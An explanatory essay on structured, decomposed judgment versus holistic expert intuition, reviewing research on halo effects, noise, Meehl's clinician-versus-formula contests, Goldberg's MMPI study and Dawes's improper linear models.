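# Structured, decomposed judgment versus holistic intuition in expert decisions

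## What it means to break a judgment into parts

People who evaluate job candidates, business plans or pieces of writing can judge each case as a whole or in parts. In holistic judgment, they consider everything they know about a case and give one overall verdict. In decomposed judgment, they list some attributes in advance, score each one separately and then combine the scores. Doctors and midwives do this when they use the Apgar score to assess newborns. They give the baby 0, 1 or 2 for each of heart rate, respiration, reflexes, muscle tone and colour, and add up the five numbers. Researchers have compared versions of the two approaches since the 1920s, mostly in hiring, university admissions, medicine and criminal justice. People who grade the answers of AI models now have to choose between them too.

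### Five candidates for one job

Suppose a committee must choose among five candidates for a middle-management position. Its members could read the files, talk to everyone and pick the person who strikes them as best. In *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) illustrate the alternative with invented numbers. The committee collects four pieces of information on each candidate: a cognitive ability test, a conscientiousness questionnaire, a "biodata" scale (scored facts about the person's background) and an interview. It converts each to a score from 1 to 5 and adds the scores. The example also includes a rating of each candidate as a whole, on the same scale.

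| Candidate | Ability test | Conscientiousness | Biodata | Interview | Simple sum | Sum with test and interview doubled | Overall impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 22 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 13 | 20.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 11 | 16 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 13.5 | 19.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 17 | 25 | 2.5 |

Meijer and colleagues treat the overall impression as an optional fifth score. A committee that used only that score would be torn between candidates 2 and 3 and would rank candidate 5 fourth. On the simple sum of the other four scores, candidate 5 wins and candidate 3 finishes last. Doubling the weight of the test and the interview, as an expert might want to, only swaps candidates 2 and 4. Candidate 5 also wins when the impression is added as a fifth score, with 19.5 points. The numbers are invented, so we cannot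 use them to judge who would make the best manager, but in this example the choice of procedure makes a large difference to how the same candidates are ranked.

### The steps inside "structure"

Advocates of "structured" decisions usually recommend several changes at once, and the changes guard against different errors.

The committee fixes the list of attributes before it meets anyone. Meijer and colleagues start earlier, by asking whether the committee wants to predict only how well someone will do the work or also whether they will be a friendly colleague. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, compare the list to a job description and describe what tends to happen without one. In the weeks before a company buys another, enthusiasm builds, the target's appealing features gain prominence, and serious problems end up in an appendix. A fixed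 list keeps those problems on the agenda, but anything left off it can no longer count, and choosing the list is itself an expert judgment. The psychologist Robert Holt argued in 1970 that judgment enters at every stage, from the choice of outcome to the choice of tests, so a "formula" depends on judgment too.

The committee also collects the same evidence on every candidate, which interviewers left to themselves do not do. According to Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, impressions form quickly and change slowly, and an interviewer who thinks a candidate is an extrovert tends to ask questions that confirm it. A structured interview uses the same preset questions for all candidates and preset scales for the answers, which removes most of the interviewer's opportunity to steer the conversation.

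The next step is to score each attribute independently of the other attributes and of colleagues' opinions, which is hard in practice. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony give the example of a venture capital firm whose staff have just seen an impressive product demonstration and feel tempted to rate the management team highly as well. Recording the two ratings separately does not make them independent if excitement about the product influences both.

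A committee can also assign the parts of a judgment to different people. *Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation* (Wang, Baharav and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of dividing the work. In the first, each evaluator reads whole applications. In the second, each evaluator reads only one or a few attributes, such as the essays, across many more applications. The second method improved calibration, meaning that evaluators applied a more consistent standard relative to the whole pool. The first was more efficient, because evaluators could stop early when an applicant was plainly too weak. The results on bias were mixed and depended on the conditions.

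Last, the committee combines the scores, either by rule, as in the table, or by forming an overall verdict only after looking at the finished profile. The mediating assessments protocol, which Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony propose for business decisions, uses the second method. They advise against explicit weights because, they argue, executives reject them and intuition is useful once it is informed by the scores. Meijer and colleagues, however, hypothesise that letting people overrule a total will make the procedure more popular but less accurate.

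### Collecting information and combining it

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer argued that researchers had paid too much attention to the expert's role in combining information and too little to the expert's role in gathering it. He classified prediction methods by whether each step was done by judgment or mechanically. An interviewer who meets a candidate and trusts the resulting hunch uses judgment for both steps. A psychologist who forms an opinion from a printout of test scores uses information collected mechanically but combines it by judgment. An equation applied to test scores uses judgment for neither. An interviewer who rates a candidate on several attributes and then adds the ratings with a formula collects by judgment and combines mechanically. Sawyer called this last method "trait ratings", and it is the closest in his scheme to decomposed judgment.

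The distinction matters because most studies vary only one of the two stages. Comparisons of experts with formulas, which the psychologist Paul Meehl made into a field with a 1954 book, test how information is combined. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) ask what to do with a given set of facts about a person. They included a study in their review only if both methods made predictions about the same people, and either both had the same information or one had only part of what the other had. In these studies, the expert often had more information than the formula and never had less.

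A formula's success over experts is not evidence against human observation. Grove and Meehl describe a scale that Wittman built in 1941 to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It used 30 variables that raters drew from the patient's social history and psychiatric examination, some of them highly interpretive. The scale did much better than the psychiatric staff's own prognoses, yet it relied on clinical impressions of the kind psychiatrists form every day.

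Studies of job interviews mostly deal with the other stage. They change the questions and the scoring scales, often several things at once, so when structured interviews do better, it is unclear which change was responsible.

The word "holistic" adds to the confusion because researchers use it in several senses. *Increasing systematicity leads to better selection decisions*, a paper on hiring tools, distinguishes a holistic rating, which is a single overall score, from holistic combination, which is merging several scores in one's head. Meijer and colleagues use the word for combination, even when the judge can explain the reasoning behind it. Wang and colleagues use it for an evaluator who reads the whole application, including one who scores every attribute separately. A committee could therefore be holistic in one sense but not the others. Here, "holistic judgment" means a single overall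 verdict, and "combination by judgment" means weighing scores in one's head.

### Noise, bias, reliability and validity

Suppose a candidate's conscientiousness deserves a 3. If four interviewers give 2, 3, 3 and 4, their scores vary randomly around the right answer, and this random variation is noise. If four other interviewers all give 4, they agree but are all one point too high, and this systematic error is bias. A third panel that gives 3, 4, 4 and 5 has both.

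Averaging judgments reduces noise but not bias. In the third panel the errors are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the mean of their squares is 1.5. Of this, 1 comes from bias, because the panel is one point too high on average, and 0.5 comes from noise. If the interviewers err independently, averaging four of them should cut the noise part to about 0.125. The bias part stays at 1, however many interviewers with the same bias the committee adds. Noise can be large in practice. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony write that when organisations check supposedly interchangeable professionals, their evaluations often differ by 50% or more.

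Reliability is the extent to which different judges, or one judge on two occasions, give the same score. Validity is the correlation between the score and the outcome it is meant to predict. A correlation of 1 means a perfect rising linear relation, and 0 means no linear relation. If four candidates score 2, 3, 4 and 5 in an interview and later receive performance ratings of 3, 2, 5 and 4, the interview's validity is 0.6. If a second interviewer gave the same scores, reliability would be perfect but validity would still be 0.6.

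Low reliability limits validity. In standard test theory, a score cannot correlate with any outcome more strongly than the square root of its own reliability, so a rating with reliability 0.36 has a validity of at most 0.6. This is why reducing noise tends to improve accuracy. But high reliability does not guarantee validity. Judges who all score candidates by height will agree closely even if height does not predict performance.

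### Halo and the persuasive impression

The halo effect is the influence of a general impression on the scores for separate attributes. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, tested it on 118 students at the University of Michigan. Each student watched one of two seven-minute interviews with the same college instructor, a Belgian with a noticeable accent. In one he came across as warm, flexible and respectful of his students. In the other he was cold and distrustful, saying he gave weekly quizzes because students could not be trusted to do the reading. Students rated how much they liked him on an 8-point scale, and the average was 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one.

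The students then rated his physical appearance, his mannerisms and his accent, each on its own scale. Most of those who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, and most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the first group liked the accent; the great majority of the second did not. Perhaps the man really did look different when he was acting cold? To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed the tapes without sound to 34 further students, whose ratings of his looks and mannerisms barely differed between versions. (A silent tape cannot settle the matter for the accent.)

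When Nisbett and Wilson asked some of the students whether liking the teacher had affected their other ratings, most said no. Students who had seen the cold version thought instead that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Just asking judges to keep the attributes apart therefore seems unlikely to remove halo, because they may believe they already do.

Halo is much harder to find in ordinary ratings, where nobody has manipulated the impression. Attribute scores usually correlate, but the attributes themselves may be correlated. As Nisbett and Wilson point out, pleasant people may really be better looking on average, in which case a judge who saw each attribute perfectly would still produce correlated scores. In *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993) suggested a moratorium on the usual halo indices in applied research because separating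 true halo from illusory halo was such a serious problem. Lower correlations between attribute scores are therefore weak evidence that a rating form has improved anyone's judgment.

A persuasive impression is any feature of a case or its presentation that raises a rating without raising the quality being rated. Halo, by contrast, happens in the judge, and a persuasive impression can affect a single score without it. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall in which male college students graded an essay that they had in full and could have judged on its merits. The students gave it a substantially higher grade when they believed an attractive woman had written it than when they believed the writer was unattractive, and the gap was especially large when the essay was poor.

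Whether a feature is relevant evidence or only a persuasive impression depends on what the judge is meant to rate. Warmth is arguably part of being a good teacher, but it has no bearing on the quality of an accent. A confident manner might be a qualification for a sales job but a distraction when a committee is hiring an accountant.

### Agreement, accuracy and resistance

Researchers can test whether separate scoring makes judges agree more by giving the same cases to several judges and comparing their scores. Testing whether it makes judges more accurate requires an outcome, such as job performance a year later. Testing whether it makes them harder to sway requires cases that are equal in quality but differ in persuasiveness. Judges rate these cases in both formats, separate and holistic, and researchers compare how far persuasiveness moves the ratings in each.

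People often answer the last question with evidence on the other two. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony write that their protocol "limits the risk that a compelling narrative will sway the board". It may well do so, but the research they rely on most is about the accuracy of structured interviews. They also say that the protocol's quantitative effects at the venture capital firm that adopted it will take years to assess.

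Suppose two candidates are equally good, but one has a charm that adds one point to any score it influences. Each score also includes independent, normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of one point. If the committee gives each candidate a single overall rating, the charming one will be rated higher about 76% of the time.

The committee could instead score four attributes and average them. If charm lifts all four scores, it is a shared error, so the average still contains the whole extra point, while the random error shrinks to half a point. The charming candidate now wins about 92% of the time. Repeated ratings would agree better than before, and the typical error would be smaller for both candidates, yet charm would decide the outcome more often. The result reverses if charm raises only the interview score and the other three scores come from tests and records. Charm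 then adds only a quarter of a point to the average, and the charming candidate wins about 64% of the time.

Much therefore depends on how many of the scores the impression affects. The students who watched the Belgian instructor rated each attribute on a separate scale, and the impression affected at least two of the three ratings.

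## Contests between experts and formulas

Much of the evidence on combining information comes from one kind of contest. Researchers take a group of people whose outcomes they can check later, such as students starting college or prisoners leaving on parole. An expert studies the information on each person and predicts what will happen. A formula also produces a prediction from all or part of the same information. The researchers then compare both sets of predictions with what happened.

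Paul Meehl reviewed the available contests in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He called combining information by judgment "clinical" and combining it by rule "statistical" or "actuarial."

### The contests in Meehl's book

The earliest contest that Grove and Meehl know of dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 parolees from Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as the type of crime and the length of the sentence, and counted how many of them experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. Two of them were right in 85% and 80% of the cases where they predicted success, slightly better than the count at 76%. Where they predicted failure, they were right in only 30% and 51% of cases, against 69% for the count. The psychiatrists could also skip some of the hardest cases by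 calling them doubtful.

Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's account of a cleaner contest, which Theodore Sarbin ran on 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk predicted their grades from high school rank and a college aptitude score, using weights from an earlier group of students. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, predicted the same grades. They had both numbers, notes from a preliminary interview, interest and personality questionnaires, an eight-page form and further test scores, and each student also came in for an interview. At the end of the term, the validity of the counsellors' predictions was 0.35 for men and 0.69 for women, compared with 0.45 and 0.70 for the clerk's. Meehl thought the difference for men was too small to be significant, but Grove and Meehl later called it significant.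 Either way, the counsellors did no better than the clerk despite having more information.

Experts sometimes predicted better than formulas. In 1936 Henry Chauncey compared a formula's predictions for 100 freshmen with those of three members of the Harvard dean's office. All four validities were in the 0.60s, and the formula ranked second. Meehl noted that a gap this small could easily be due to chance in a sample that size.

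Meehl counted 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strict he was, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the expert or better. (Grove and Meehl later reclassified the exception as a tie because its statistics were inflated.) He was more cautious about this evidence than his reputation suggests. Nearly all the studies tested predictions of success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis. Little was known about how skilled the clinicians were. Some researchers had fitted the formula's weights to the same people whose outcomes they then "predicted", which makes a formula look more accurate than it is, although others had used crude weights, which puts it at a disadvantage. Only five studies evaluated clinicians one by one, and Meehl wondered whether the best clinician in a study was really good or just "the momentarily luckiest fellow".

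### Twenty-nine clinicians and 861 test profiles

Meehl later collected data that could answer some of these doubts, and Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the data in *Man versus Model of Man*. The task was to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire scored on a set of scales. Meehl chose this task because it seemed to favour the experts. Psychologists who used the MMPI believed that the pattern of scores mattered, so adding up the scores should have been a poor substitute for expert judgment.

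The profiles came from 861 patients at seven hospitals and clinics whom staff had diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists of varying experience rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, assigning a fixed number of profiles to each step. Goldberg compared their ratings with a formula that adds three of the profile's scale scores and subtracts two others. He used the hospital diagnosis as the outcome, and the table gives the validities.

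| Site | Profiles | Formula | Typical clinician | Average of all 29 | Best clinician at that site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| B | 77 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| C | 103 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| D | 42 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| E | 181 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| F | 166 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| G | 200 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
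| All | 861 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The typical clinician beat the formula at one of the seven sites. The best clinician at each site beat it at three, but this was a different person from site to site. Over all 861 profiles, no clinician beat the formula, and the least accurate had a validity of 0.14. Meehl's suspicion that such winners were lucky seems to have been right, at least for this task.

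The column for the average of all 29 clinicians helps to explain why they lost. Averaging removed most of their noise and raised validity from 0.28 to 0.35. The remaining gap to the formula's 0.44 must come mostly from errors the clinicians shared, presumably giving some scales too much weight and others too little.

The clinicians were right, to a small extent, that the pattern mattered. Goldberg removed from both their ratings and the diagnoses everything that a weighted sum of the scales could reproduce. The remainders still correlated at 0.08 for the typical clinician, so the clinicians did see something that a weighted sum misses. It was too little to make up for their inconsistency, and Goldberg found that a linear model of a clinician's own ratings was usually more accurate than the clinician.

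The contest also has weaknesses. The "true" answer was a diagnosis by other clinicians, and Goldberg lists only three sites (B, D and E) as uncontaminated, probably because staff elsewhere may have known the test results when they made the diagnosis. The formula was ahead at all three. Goldberg had also compared a very large number of formulas in his earlier work on these data, and the best of many formulas tends to look a little better than it is. But luck is unlikely to have put the same five-scale sum ahead of the typical clinician at six sites.

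### Adding up the contests

In 1996 Grove and Meehl summarised 136 studies containing 617 comparisons of experts with formulas, and Grove and colleagues published the full analysis in 2000. The studies covered medical and psychiatric diagnosis, success in jobs and training, parole violations and bankruptcies. Grove and Meehl counted a study for one side only if that side was more accurate by a margin roughly as large as that between 50% and 60% correct predictions. By this standard 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were ties and 8 favoured the expert.

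In the 2000 paper, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and experts in 6% to 16%, depending on the analysis. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts and formulas therefore performed about equally well in a large share of the contests. Grove and Meehl would score these ties for the formula because it is usually cheaper. Meehl once calculated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. The lower cost is a good reason to use formulas, but it isn't evidence that they are more accurate.

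Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas in which experts excel, but they found none. The eight studies that favoured experts had no obvious feature in common. Training and experience made almost no difference to how clinicians did against the formula. But in the 2000 analysis, clinicians did relatively worse when the information included material from a clinical interview, which is surprising if we think of an interview as extra evidence.

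Other researchers have since redone the count for particular fields. A 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, covering 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found formulas "somewhat" more accurate overall and 13% more accurate in the most rigorous studies. Formulas were 17% more accurate at predicting violent or criminal behaviour, according to a Palo Alto University article on risk assessment. The two meta-analyses searched several decades of the same literature, so they do not independently confirm each other.

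For hiring and admissions, the main source is a 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel and colleagues. They compared combining the same kinds of information by rule and by judgment, including judgment by people who knew the job and the organisation. The validity for job performance was 0.44 by rule and 0.28 by judgment, coincidentally the same two figures as in Goldberg's contest. A selection committee can therefore collect good information on each candidate and lose more than a third of its predictive value by combining it through discussion rather than by rule.

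A more recent synthesis, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), combined 31 studies with 45,673 judgments of whether someone would offend. It included only studies that compared a risk assessment tool directly with unstructured judgment. The tools' total scores predicted violent offending, sexual offending and offending of any kind significantly better than unstructured judgment did. With many such tools, an assessor rates a person on a list of items and adds up the ratings, so these studies are closer to decomposed judgment than Goldberg's study is.

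### Doctors against diagnostic rules

Doctors have done better against formulas than psychologists have. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015), reviewed 31 studies of 13 conditions, including blood clots, fractures and throat infections. Each study applied a diagnostic rule and a doctor's judgment to the same patients and checked both against an objective test. The review compared how many patients each method classified as free of the disease and how many of those patients were in fact ill.

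The rule and the doctors missed a similar share of diagnoses in 36 of 46 comparisons. The rule missed more in eight and fewer in two. In nine of those 36, the rule cleared more patients, which would have spared some of them further tests. No rule both missed fewer diagnoses and cleared more patients.

Sanders and colleagues think the differences mostly reflect the risk threshold each side uses. Suppose a doctor sends home 60 of 100 patients, two of whom turn out to be ill, while a rule clears only 40 and misses nobody. The rule is safer but less efficient, so the better choice depends on how bad it is to miss a case. Two methods that rank patients by risk equally well could produce these results with different thresholds. Grove and Meehl's summary put accuracy on a single scale, so it does not show such trade-offs.

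Sanders and colleagues also judged 27 of the 31 studies to be at high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects, and the biases do not all favour the same side. Researchers often applied the rule afterwards, when they may already have known the diagnosis, which favours the rule. But doctors often recorded their findings on a structured form, which may have improved their judgment. Some also knew that every patient would have an X-ray anyway, so they could safely say that a bone was not broken. In two of the three studies of ankle and foot injuries, the Ottawa ankle rules (a short checklist for deciding who needs an X-ray) picked out more patients for X-rays than the doctors did. Yet in a randomised trial, doctors who applied the rules ordered X-rays for 79% of patients, while emergency doctors using their own judgment ordered them for 99.6%.

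### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known argument for letting experts overrule a formula. A formula might give Professor X a 0.84 probability of going to the cinema on a Friday night, but if we learn that he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast, we should obviously ignore the formula. Each such fact is too rare for anyone to have put it into the equation, but there are so many different ones that together they might affect a sizable number of cases.

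Grove and Meehl answer with simple arithmetic. Suppose an expert and a formula make yes-or-no predictions about 100 people and disagree on 20. On the other 80, both are right or both are wrong. In each of the 20 disagreements exactly one is right, so the expert does better overall only by being right in more than 10. Experts almost never do better in the contests, so they must usually be wrong when they depart from the formula. Few of their reasons for departing from it are as clear as a hip cast, which anyone can see and which certainly keeps a person at home. A parole board that makes an exception because a prisoner seems remorseful may be wrong about the remorse, and also about whether remorse prevents crime.

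Grove and Meehl themselves point out a gap in the argument. Experts also depart from a formula because they weigh the same facts badly or inconsistently. Suppose that 4 of the 20 disagreements involve real broken legs and the expert is right about all of them. In the other 16 the expert is just inconsistent and is right 5 times. The expert then gets 9 of the 20 right and the formula gets 11, even though every deliberate exception was sound. Somebody who followed the formula except in those 4 cases would get 15 right. Grove and Meehl therefore suggest that experts should overrule the formula only when the case for doing so is very clear. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the idea.

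Some studies have tested experts who see a formula's prediction and are free to depart from it. One of the contests in Meehl's book, a study by Melton, involved 14 counsellors and 543 students. Counsellors who knew the formula's prediction tended to be less accurate than the formula alone, although the difference was of borderline significance. But knowing the prediction helped the weaker counsellors, who then did as well as the good ones. Five of Sanders and colleagues' comparisons set a rule alone against doctors who could use both the rule and their own judgment. In two of these, the rule alone missed more diagnoses. In two others, it missed no more and cleared more patients. Five comparisons are too few to settle which approach is better.

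In 2023, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of these judges did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events. So overruling a formula is sometimes justified, and a minority of experts can recognise when.

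In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a compatible result for people working with AI systems. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was more accurate and to hurt when the AI was. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have improved a great deal since, so the AI is probably the more accurate of the two more often now.

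### Expertise in seeing and expertise in weighing

Besides arguing that judgment enters into every formula, Robert Holt criticised details of several contests and suggested that prediction may not be an important part of clinical work compared with understanding the patient. Dawes replied in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that understanding somebody ought to give you at least some ability to predict what they will do. Grove and Meehl add that a therapist who chooses a treatment is already predicting that it will work better than the alternatives. These replies seem right to me only for decisions, because a patient may value being understood even if it changes no decision.

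Dawes largely agrees with Holt about the role of judgment in collecting information. He argues that experts are good at knowing what to look for and at coding it, but bad at combining it. He cites a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded a number of features, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the features the doctors had coded did predict survival when Einhorn combined them in a regression equation.

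Meehl's book describes a similar case. Skilled judges read interviews and rated several fairly complex factors in each. A crude index built from their ratings predicted the clients' later progress with a validity of 0.62, which fell to a still high 0.52 on 47 new cases. When the same judges predicted progress directly from the same interviews, their predictions had no validity and they did not agree with one another.

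These two studies come closest to a contest between decomposed and holistic judgment, because the same people gave both separate scores and an overall verdict on the same material. They suggest that experts can notice useful information and then fail to use it. However, both formulas used weights or factors chosen after the outcomes were known, an advantage that a committee hiring its first middle manager would not have.

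Intuition may still be reliable in some fields. In a 2009 paper, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist known for his admiring studies of experienced firefighters, tried to agree on when to trust it. They concluded that the environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, and that the expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. They warned that an expert's confidence is a poor sign that these conditions hold.

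The contests fit this account reasonably well. A parole psychiatrist may never hear what became of a prisoner, and a college counsellor's feedback arrives months later, mixed up with everything else that happened to the student. An emergency doctor can often learn within hours whether there was a clot or a fracture. Doctors did about as well as the formulas in Sanders and colleagues' review, whereas psychologists did not in Goldberg's contest. The account also explains why experience made so little difference in Grove and Meehl's data, since years of practice without feedback should teach very little. But this comparison was made after the fact, and the medical studies also differ in how they measured success and in how good the formulas were. Nobody has designed a set of contests that varies only the feedback.

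### Coded inputs and charming people

In contests like these, the expert and the formula both start from information that somebody has already turned into numbers or categories, such as an MMPI profile, a biopsy, or a list of 21 facts from a prison file. Reading such material does not expose the expert to flattery, so the results have little bearing on whether an expert can resist a persuasive person.

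A few contests did include a live encounter. Melton's counsellors predicted students' grades straight after talking to each student for 45 minutes to an hour, and they overestimated them. The students may have made a good impression, but the counsellors might have been just as optimistic after reading a file, and Melton had no group that only read files. In the 2000 meta-analysis, clinicians did worse when they had interview material, and the reason is similarly unclear. Interviews may have swayed them, or may simply have given them more irrelevant detail to weigh inconsistently. The contests did not compare equally promising people who differed in persuasiveness, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

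A formula offers some protection against personal impressions because it uses only the factors on its list. A parole applicant's charm cannot affect a total made up of age, sentence and previous offences. This protection is lost if one of the inputs is itself someone's impression. Grove and Meehl allow a formula to include a nurse's note that a patient is "uncooperative". If the patient had only annoyed the nurse, that annoyance would go into the total with the same weight every time.

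## Why simple sums of scores predict well

Some of the formulas that predicted better than the experts were very crude. Burgess counted favourable and unfavourable facts about each parolee, and the formula that Goldberg compared with 29 clinicians just added three test scales and subtracted two. In a series of papers in the 1970s, the psychologist Robyn Dawes tried to explain why such formulas predict so well. He distinguished proper linear models, whose weights a statistician has fitted to known outcomes, from improper ones, whose weights are set in some other way, such as by an expert's hunches, at random or equally for every cue. A committee that scores attributes separately and adds up the scores is using an improper model, so Dawes's results bear directly on decomposed judgment.

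### Building the sum

The first step is to standardise the cues. Dawes compares two applicants to a graduate programme. One scored 750 on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American admissions test, and has a grade average of 3.3 out of 4. The other has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers gives 753.3 and 683.7, so the grades make almost no difference. To standardise a cue, you subtract the group's average and divide by its standard deviation. Suppose applicants average 650 on the test with a standard deviation of 50, and 3.5 on grades with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first applicant is then at +2 on the test and −1 on grades, for a total of 1. The second is at +0.6 and +1, for a total of 1.6, and so ranks higher.

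Next, you set the sign of each score so that a higher value always means the outcome is more likely. Psychiatric patients are more likely to be psychotic the higher they score on the MMPI's schizophrenia scale and the lower they score on its depression scale, so a formula for psychosis should subtract the depression score. If the middle values of a cue are best, you can rescore each value by how good it is. Finally, you add up the scores.

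A doctor once asked Dawes whether a model that simply adds up scores could predict how well he and his wife got along. Dawes proposed the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of fighting. A colleague had data from 42 couples in Missouri. All 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love, but only two of the 30 happy couples did. In Oregon, the difference correlated 0.40 with the self-rated happiness of 27 people, although neither count was a significant predictor alone. A study of 28 couples in Texas found a correlation of 0.81, but people rated their marriages after keeping the tally, and one of them decided to get a divorce because of the tally.

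### Five comparisons

In 1974 Dawes and Bernard Corrigan compared people's judgments with several kinds of sum, using five studies. The first is Goldberg's contest. In the second and third, 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois and 41 at the University of Oregon, respectively, predicted the first-year grades of the same 90 Illinois psychology students from 10 cues, such as test scores and ratings by peers. The fourth is about graduate students in Dawes's department. In the fifth, a laboratory study by Yntema and Torgerson, people estimated the "value" of ellipses from their size, shape and greyness, and learned the right answer after each one.

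| Prediction | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Best weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades, by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades, by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
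| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

All the numbers are validities. The fourth row covers 111 students whom the Oregon faculty rated in 1969 on a scale from 1, for those who had dropped out in academic difficulty, to 5, for outstanding ones. The admissions committee's original ratings had a validity of 0.19, and a linear model that imitated the committee reached 0.25. Dawes used only three cues: the GRE, undergraduate grades and how selective the student's college was. With random positive weights these reached 0.39 on average, and with equal weights 0.48. Weights that Dawes fitted to half of the students and tested on the other half reached only 0.38. The 0.54 in the last column comes from weights fitted and tested on the same students, so nobody could have relied on it in advance.

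The committee's 0.19 is the least reliable number in the row, because the committee had changed its rating scale and Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students. With so few students, the true validity could easily lie anywhere between about −0.25 and 0.55. The other rows are more reliable. None of the 80 Illinois judges beat the equal-weights sum, and only 5 of Goldberg's 29 clinicians did, so the averages do not hide a large group of outstanding judges.

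Even the better numbers in that row are low. A dean told Dawes that the committee's validity was about 0.2 and the formula's about 0.4, and that "Twice nothing is nothing." The formula accounts for 16% of the variance between students and the committee for 4%. Dawes thought the dean was wrong to assume that anyone could predict the other 84%. A student may join a research group that falls apart, or meet brilliant colleagues, and nothing in the application could reveal either.

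The outcome in this row is also a set of opinions, in this case faculty ratings. Dawes defends using them by arguing that the faculty's impressions largely determine what job a student gets. But a student who charms the faculty will presumably get a high rating, and failing to predict that can only make the three cues look less accurate.

### Models of the judge

To build the model of a judge in the second column, you collect the judge's verdicts on many cases, find the weights on the cues that best reproduce them, and then use those weights in place of the judge. Henry Wallace, later Franklin Roosevelt's vice-president, suggested something similar in 1923 for studying how experts judged corn. The method requires no information about outcomes, so a new admissions committee could use it before any of its students had graduated.

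A model that copies a judge is usually more accurate than the judge. This was true for all 80 Illinois students, 40 of the 41 Oregon students and 25 of Goldberg's 29 clinicians. When Goldberg built the models from only a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the clinicians 72% of the time.

Goldberg explained the result by splitting a judge's validity into parts. The best possible weights produced totals with a validity of 0.46. The weights that best described the typical clinician's ratings produced totals that correlated 0.68 with those, so the model of the clinician had a validity of 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The clinician's actual ratings correlated only 0.77 with this model, because people get tired and bored and rate the same profile differently on different days, and this lowers the validity to 0.24. What the clinicians saw in the profiles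 beyond any weighted sum adds a little under 0.05, which brings their validity to between 0.28 and 0.29. The typical clinician therefore lost more through inconsistency than they gained from subtlety.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians also removes most of the inconsistency, so a model of the average did no better than the average itself (0.33 against 0.35). Modelling one judge and averaging many both reduce this error, and the choice between them depends largely on whether you can get ratings from 29 clinicians.

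In 1971 Dawes had offered an account more flattering to experts, in which a model of their judgments keeps their valid principles and discards the effects of headaches and distractions. Dawes (1972) retracted it in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, writing "I was wrong." He had asked a research assistant to build 10,000 models for each study, using random weights with the correct signs. These models are as consistent as a model of the judge, so the judge's model should predict better if experts know something useful about how much each cue matters.

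In the table, the models of the judges predict better than the models with random weights for the psychiatric patients (by 0.01) and the ellipses, and worse in the other three studies. Dawes was not quite ready to give up the idea that a model captures the essence of expertise, but these results barely support it. The judges contributed the choice of cues and their signs, but their weights predicted about as well as random ones.

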